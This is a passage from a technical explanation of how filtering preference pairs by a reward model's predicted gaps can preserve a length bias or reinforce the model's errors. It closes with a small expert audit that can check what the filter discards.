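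These figures assume that the developer knows the true gaps. Filtering by a reward model's own scores adds another risk, because a small predicted gap can hide a real difference. Suppose the model adds an undeserved half point for every hundred words. If answer A is better by 1 point but answer B is 200 words longer, the predicted gap is zero and the filter discards the pair. If A is instead the longer answer by 200 words, the predicted gap is 2 and the filter keeps the pair.

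The filter therefore removes many of the comparisons that could correct the bias. Suppose differences in quality and length are independent and standard normal, and the first model adds half a point for each unit of length. After the developer discards the 40% of pairs with the smallest predicted gaps, the two differences have a correlation of 0.19 in the remaining pairs. A new model that can measure quality directly may still learn the right weights, though with less evidence. One that has to infer quality from clues such as length will overestimate how well length predicts quality.

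Dropping labels that contradict the model can do more damage. Suppose the first model prefers B by 2 points when A is really better by 1. Careful raters choose A 73% of the time. A filter that removes those labels leaves only the 27% that favour B, so every label the next model learns from on this pair repeats the mistake. The filter of Lin and colleagues would keep all the labels on this pair, because it depends only on the size of the predicted gap. FA-DPO can make a similar error if its slip-rate model attributes the contradictions to careless raters.

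A small audit can show whether a filter is discarding close calls or pairs the reward model can't tell apart but people can. The developer draws 100 discarded pairs at random and has two experts judge each one independently. If the pairs are close, the experts should agree about half the time. If they agree on about 82 pairs, each expert's flip rate is only around 10%, and the reward model fails to detect differences that the experts can see.
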